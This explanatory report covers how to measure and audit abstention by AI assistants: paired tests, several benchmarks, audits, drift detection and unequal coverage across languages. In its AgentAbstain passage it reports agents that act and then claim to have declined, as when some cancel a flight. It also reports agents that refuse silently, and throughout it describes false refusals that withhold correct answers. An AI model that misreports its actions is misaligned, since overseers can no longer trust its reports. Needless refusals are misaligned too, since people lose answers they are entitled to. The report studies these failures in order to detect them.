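Testers should grade answers to the altered cases by whether the file supports them. If testers removed an applicant's lease and the assistant still answers "eligible," the answer should count as wrong even if the applicant does live in the district, because the assistant guessed.

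Each altered case should stay in the test set next to its original. One test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) has 100 questions, all of which call for abstention. A gate scored 98 to 100% on it, but a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored 100%.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which act through software tools as well as answering, on a benchmark made entirely of paired tasks. The second task in each pair differs from the first in one detail, such as a missing parameter, a failed tool or two records that disagree. An agent passes a pair only if it does the first task and openly declines the second. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random between acting and declining can expect at most 25%.

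The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the 263 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Both companies have since released newer models. The two models failed in different ways. Gemini did 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and declined 65.4% of those it should have declined, while Opus did 76.5% and declined 79.0%. An office that mainly wants to avoid wrong decisions would prefer Opus, but the paired score counts both kinds of failure equally.

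Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, and models passed 28% of its pairs on average, so the office should include plenty of files with two conflicting leases. Models differed widely in how they responded when a tool failed. Among pairs whose ordinary version the model had completed, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 declined every time, and DeepSeek V3.2 declined 31% of the time.

Liu and colleagues examined the log of each agent's actions as well as its final message. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent held back without telling the user, a silent refusal. In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have declined. Seven models, for example, cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. The office's testers should likewise compare what the assistant did with what the applicant's page shows.

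Pairs also reveal whether a model abstains because of the evidence or out of habit. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. In a second version of every question, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. Abstention rose by only five percentage points on average. The published figures imply roughly these results for three of the models:

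| Model | Right answer offered: right | Wrong | Abstained | Right answer removed: wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 26% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 98% | 2% |

A test with only the second version, which removes the right option, would put Astra first and miss that it also abstains on 63% of questions when the right option is listed. Wilcox and colleagues count all of these as false abstentions, which is harsh, since a model that doesn't know the answer should abstain in either version. When Astra did answer the first version, it was right about 92% of the time, compared with 58% for Sol. The rise in its wrong answers from 3% in the first version to 26% in the second is more worrying, because it suggests that Astra picked a wrong option on many questions it had got right before.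 Language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, though, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible.

### Four measures side by side

The office should report at least four measures together: coverage, selective risk, the *false-refusal rate* (the share of correct draft answers that the gate withholds) and the total points at its chosen penalty, L = 4.

| Policy | Wrong answers released | Selective risk | Coverage | False-refusal rate | Points |
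|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 310 | 31% | 100% | 0% | −550 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 40 | 10% | 40% | 48% | **200** |
| Threshold 0.9 | 10 | 5% | 20% | 72% | 150 |
| Never answer | 0 | – | 0% | 100% | 0 |

An assistant that never answers gives no wrong answers, so it scores best on that count. Its selective risk is undefined (zero divided by zero), but a careless report might print it as 0%. Coverage and the false-refusal rate reveal its failure to answer, but an assistant that always answers scores perfectly on both. Only the points rank the threshold of 0.8 first, and they depend on the value of L.

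Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, give a formula for the share of all cases in which the system withholds a right answer:

accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective risk)

For the benefits assistant, this is 0.69 − 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.33, or 330 cases in 1,000. The 0.69 is the accuracy of all drafts, including those the gate blocks, so the office has to store every draft. If the model itself abstains, there is no draft, so testers have to make it guess, as Zong and colleagues did.

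The report needs a separate line for cases where the assistant should withhold an answer, showing the share that it answered anyway. If the office combined these with the other cases, the overall result would depend on how many of each kind the test happened to include.

### AA-Omniscience

The best-known public ranking that penalises wrong answers is probably AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how it works. Models answer difficult factual questions on 42 topics without web search or other tools, after an instruction to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then marks each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Three measures follow from the counts:

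- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score uses the office's points system with L = 1. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not comparable with the original ones. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the current version.

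On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and an accuracy of 79%, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, which is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

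That sounds worse than it is for a user, because only about 13% of the answers Fable 5.2 gives are wrong. The hallucination rate excludes right answers, so it can differ greatly between models that make the same number of mistakes. Suppose two models each get 12 questions in 100 wrong. If the first gets 79 right and abstains on 9, its rate is 57%. If the second gets 40 right and abstains on 48, its rate is 20%.

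A model with a low hallucination rate can also be unreliable when it does answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. If a model with that rate got 5% of the questions right, it would get 7.6% wrong, so about 60% of its answers would be errors. A model that never answered would have the best possible hallucination rate, zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the net score has a similar flaw, because a model that always abstained would score zero, which would have placed fourth in 2025.

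The benefits assistant would get these results at its various thresholds:

| Threshold | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **69%** | 38 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 63% | **46** | 46% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 42 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 32 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 18 | 1% |
| Never answer | 0% | 0 | **0%** |

A different threshold scores best on each measure, and none of them is 0.8, the best threshold when L = 4. The choice of model also depends on the penalty L. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 would earn about 31 points at L = 4 but lose about 29 at L = 9, so an office with the higher penalty shouldn't use it on such questions without a gate.

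Combining the measures doesn't necessarily help. The company's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If Fable 5.2 replaced one abstention in every 100 questions with a right answer, it would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy but lose 0.14 because its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20. Its overall score would fall by about 0.04 even though it answered more questions correctly.

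Every question in AA-Omniscience has a definite answer, so it covers only the first kind of case in the office's test set. It also scores every abstention as zero, whether or not the model could have answered correctly, so it doesn't measure false refusals.

### AbstentionBench and later tests

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers more kinds of unanswerable questions, with more than 35,000 of them across 20 datasets. For some of the mathematics and science questions, they copied an answerable problem and deleted everything before its final sentence. Their main measure is *recall*, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. A model that always abstains would have perfect recall, so they also checked how many abstentions were justified and found that needless ones were rare.

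One study tested 20 models, all now old, and measured recall, the share of questions a model should have declined to answer that it did decline. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed almost the same. Reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

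Tests of newer models give mixed results. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) describes a test of whether models that plan a robot's actions decline faulty instructions. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The six models abstained on 41.3% of instructions about an object that wasn't there, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects. More reasoning effort lowered abstention in the GPT-5.4 family, consistent with the 2025 results. On the paired agent tasks, though, Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models declined correctly more often than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better than older ones at doing tasks but worse at declining them. The office can't assume that an upgrade improves both abilities, so it should rerun its paired tests whenever the model changes.

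### Auditing withheld answers

Since complaints reveal few false refusals, the office has to look for them. Each month it could draw 100 withheld answers at random and ask caseworkers to decide the cases from the files, without seeing the drafts. In the test, 330 of the 600 withheld answers were right, so the audit should find about 55 right answers. If the underlying rate stays the same, the number should fall between 45 and 65 in about 19 months out of 20.

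That result does not justify lowering the threshold, because at L = 4 a group of withheld answers is worth releasing only if more than 80% of them are right.

Answers just below the threshold are the most likely to meet that standard, so the office should take a second sample of 100 answers with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8. It expects about 75 of these to be right. If caseworkers find that 87 or more are right, the true share is very likely above 80%, and the office should lower its threshold to 0.7.

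Some systems can skip the review and release a few withheld answers at random to see what happens. This suits an automated code reviewer, because a bad suggestion takes only a minute of a developer's time. In the benefits office, each answer released this way would lose 1.25 points on average (0.55 − 0.45 × 4). A caseworker's review would gain 0.15 points (0.55 − 0.4, the earlier figure for staff time), because more than half of the reviewed applicants would get a right answer they had been waiting for.

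Caseworkers should also check the reason for each refusal. If the assistant asked for proof of address when the lease was already in the file, the problem is how it reads documents, and changing the threshold won't fix it. A separate sample of 100 released answers shows whether selective risk has changed since the office measured it before opening day. If it hasn't, about 10 of the answers should be wrong.

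### Detecting drift

*Drift* is a change in the cases, the rules or the system after the office has set its threshold. The easiest warning sign to check is a change in the confidence scores, because nobody has to grade anything. Coverage was 40% in the test. Chance would rarely move it by more than four points in 1,000 new cases, so a fall to 33% means something has changed.

To find out why coverage has fallen, the office can run the same 100 old files through the assistant every week. If their scores change, the cause is in the system. Perhaps the supplier has updated the model or somebody has edited the prompt. If their scores stay the same while coverage falls, the applicants have changed, for example because a factory has closed and more self-employed people are applying.

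Confidence scores can also stay the same while the answers get worse, and only grading the answers can reveal this. Suppose the income limit rises in April and nobody updates the assistant's rules. Its confidence scores and 40% coverage will stay the same, but it will reject people who now qualify.

Statisticians have a standard method for spotting such a change quickly, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM. Suppose caseworkers grade 50 released answers a week, and the office wants to know if the error rate doubles from 10% to 20%. It keeps a running total that starts at zero:

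1. Each wrong answer adds 0.85.
2. Each right answer subtracts 0.15, but the total never goes below zero.
3. If the total reaches 4, the office investigates.

At an error rate of 10%, the total falls by 0.05 per answer on average, so it stays near zero. At 20%, it rises by 0.05 per answer on average and typically reaches the limit of 4 after about 60 answers, in the second week. False alarms would occur roughly once per thousand graded answers, or two or three times a year. A higher limit would give fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real change.

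### Who gets fewer answers

All these figures are averages, which can hide the uneven abstention that Jülich warned about. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups, because a model's uncertainty is concentrated in the groups that its data under-represent.

Yao and colleagues measured how much abstention varies across languages. They used three commercial interfaces that take a question with a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option. They gave these interfaces the same 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages, and a gate released the top option only if its probability was at least 0.9. For "Hey siri what's the time" in English, the top option from OpenAI's gpt-6-luna had a probability of 0.98. The probability was 0.52 for the Swahili version and 0.30 for the Javanese one, although the top option was correct in all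 three languages.

| Interface | Coverage, English | Coverage, Swahili | Coverage, Javanese | Right but withheld, English | Right but withheld, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% | 36% | 27% | 22% | 32% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 47% | 16% | 33% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% | 55% | 13% | 24% |

Among requests that an interface got right in both English and another language, the gate released the English version 9 to 12 percentage points more often on average. Selective risk never went above 8.2% in any language, so an operator who watched only that measure would have missed this gap. Calibration error didn't reveal it on gpt-6-luna either.

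Setting a separate threshold for each language, to allow 5% errors, still left English coverage 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. Translating each request into English first worked better, cutting the gap at the 0.9 threshold to about one point, although English still led when every language had the same error target.

In some languages, a model's confidence scores do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters on exam questions in 16 African languages. The AUROC of token probability was 0.60 in those languages and 0.82 in English. To keep its error rate at the English level, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions. Recalibration didn't raise that share because it can't change how the answers rank by confidence.

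Grimbly warns that the AUROC gap between English and African languages nearly disappears if the comparison uses only the hardest English questions, because the confidence scores rank answers to those questions just as badly. The gap may therefore arise because the questions are harder for the models in African languages, rather than because they are worse at estimating whether their answers are correct. The cause affects what a developer should repair, but an applicant who writes in Swahili gets few answers in either case.

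The choice of confidence score also affects how evenly a system answers across groups. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, compared two scores for programs that classify photographs of birds. At 80% coverage, the margin score produced gaps in coverage between groups 2.5 to 5.5 times as large as those from the model's highest raw output. The background of the photograph was shifting the margin. But programs using the highest raw output made more errors overall, so Sahoo and colleagues recommend judging each group's coverage and selective risk together.

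The method in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* keeps every group's error rate within the same limit, but a group whose cases are harder for the model still gets fewer answers. Like Jülich, the paper advises operators to monitor each group separately.

Suppose 200 of the benefits office's 1,000 applicants write in a second language. If the gate answers 20% of them and 45% of the other 800, overall coverage is still 40%. A random audit of 100 withheld answers would include only about 27 from this group, too few to judge, so the office should draw a separate sample for each group.

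The audits will also show what to repair. If the second-language drafts are right as often as the others but the gate withholds more of them, the problem is the score, and translation or a different score may help. If the drafts are wrong more often, it is correct to withhold more of them, and those applicants need a better model or a caseworker who speaks their language.

### Signs of a failing policy

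| Sign | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Complaints and coverage fall together | Managers are raising the threshold to avoid complaints |
| More than 80% of answers just below the threshold are right | The threshold is too high, or the score needs recalibration |
| The assistant abstains as often on complete files as on files with a document removed | It abstains out of habit and not because of the evidence |
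| The same old files get different scores | Somebody has changed the model, the prompt or the software |
| Coverage shifts but the old files score as before | Different people are applying |
| Coverage is steady but more released answers are wrong | The rules have changed and the assistant's copy is out of date |
| Nobody has seen a "could not check" result in months | The software may be recording broken checks as passed or failed |
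| One group's withheld answers are right more often than other groups' | The score underrates that group's answers |
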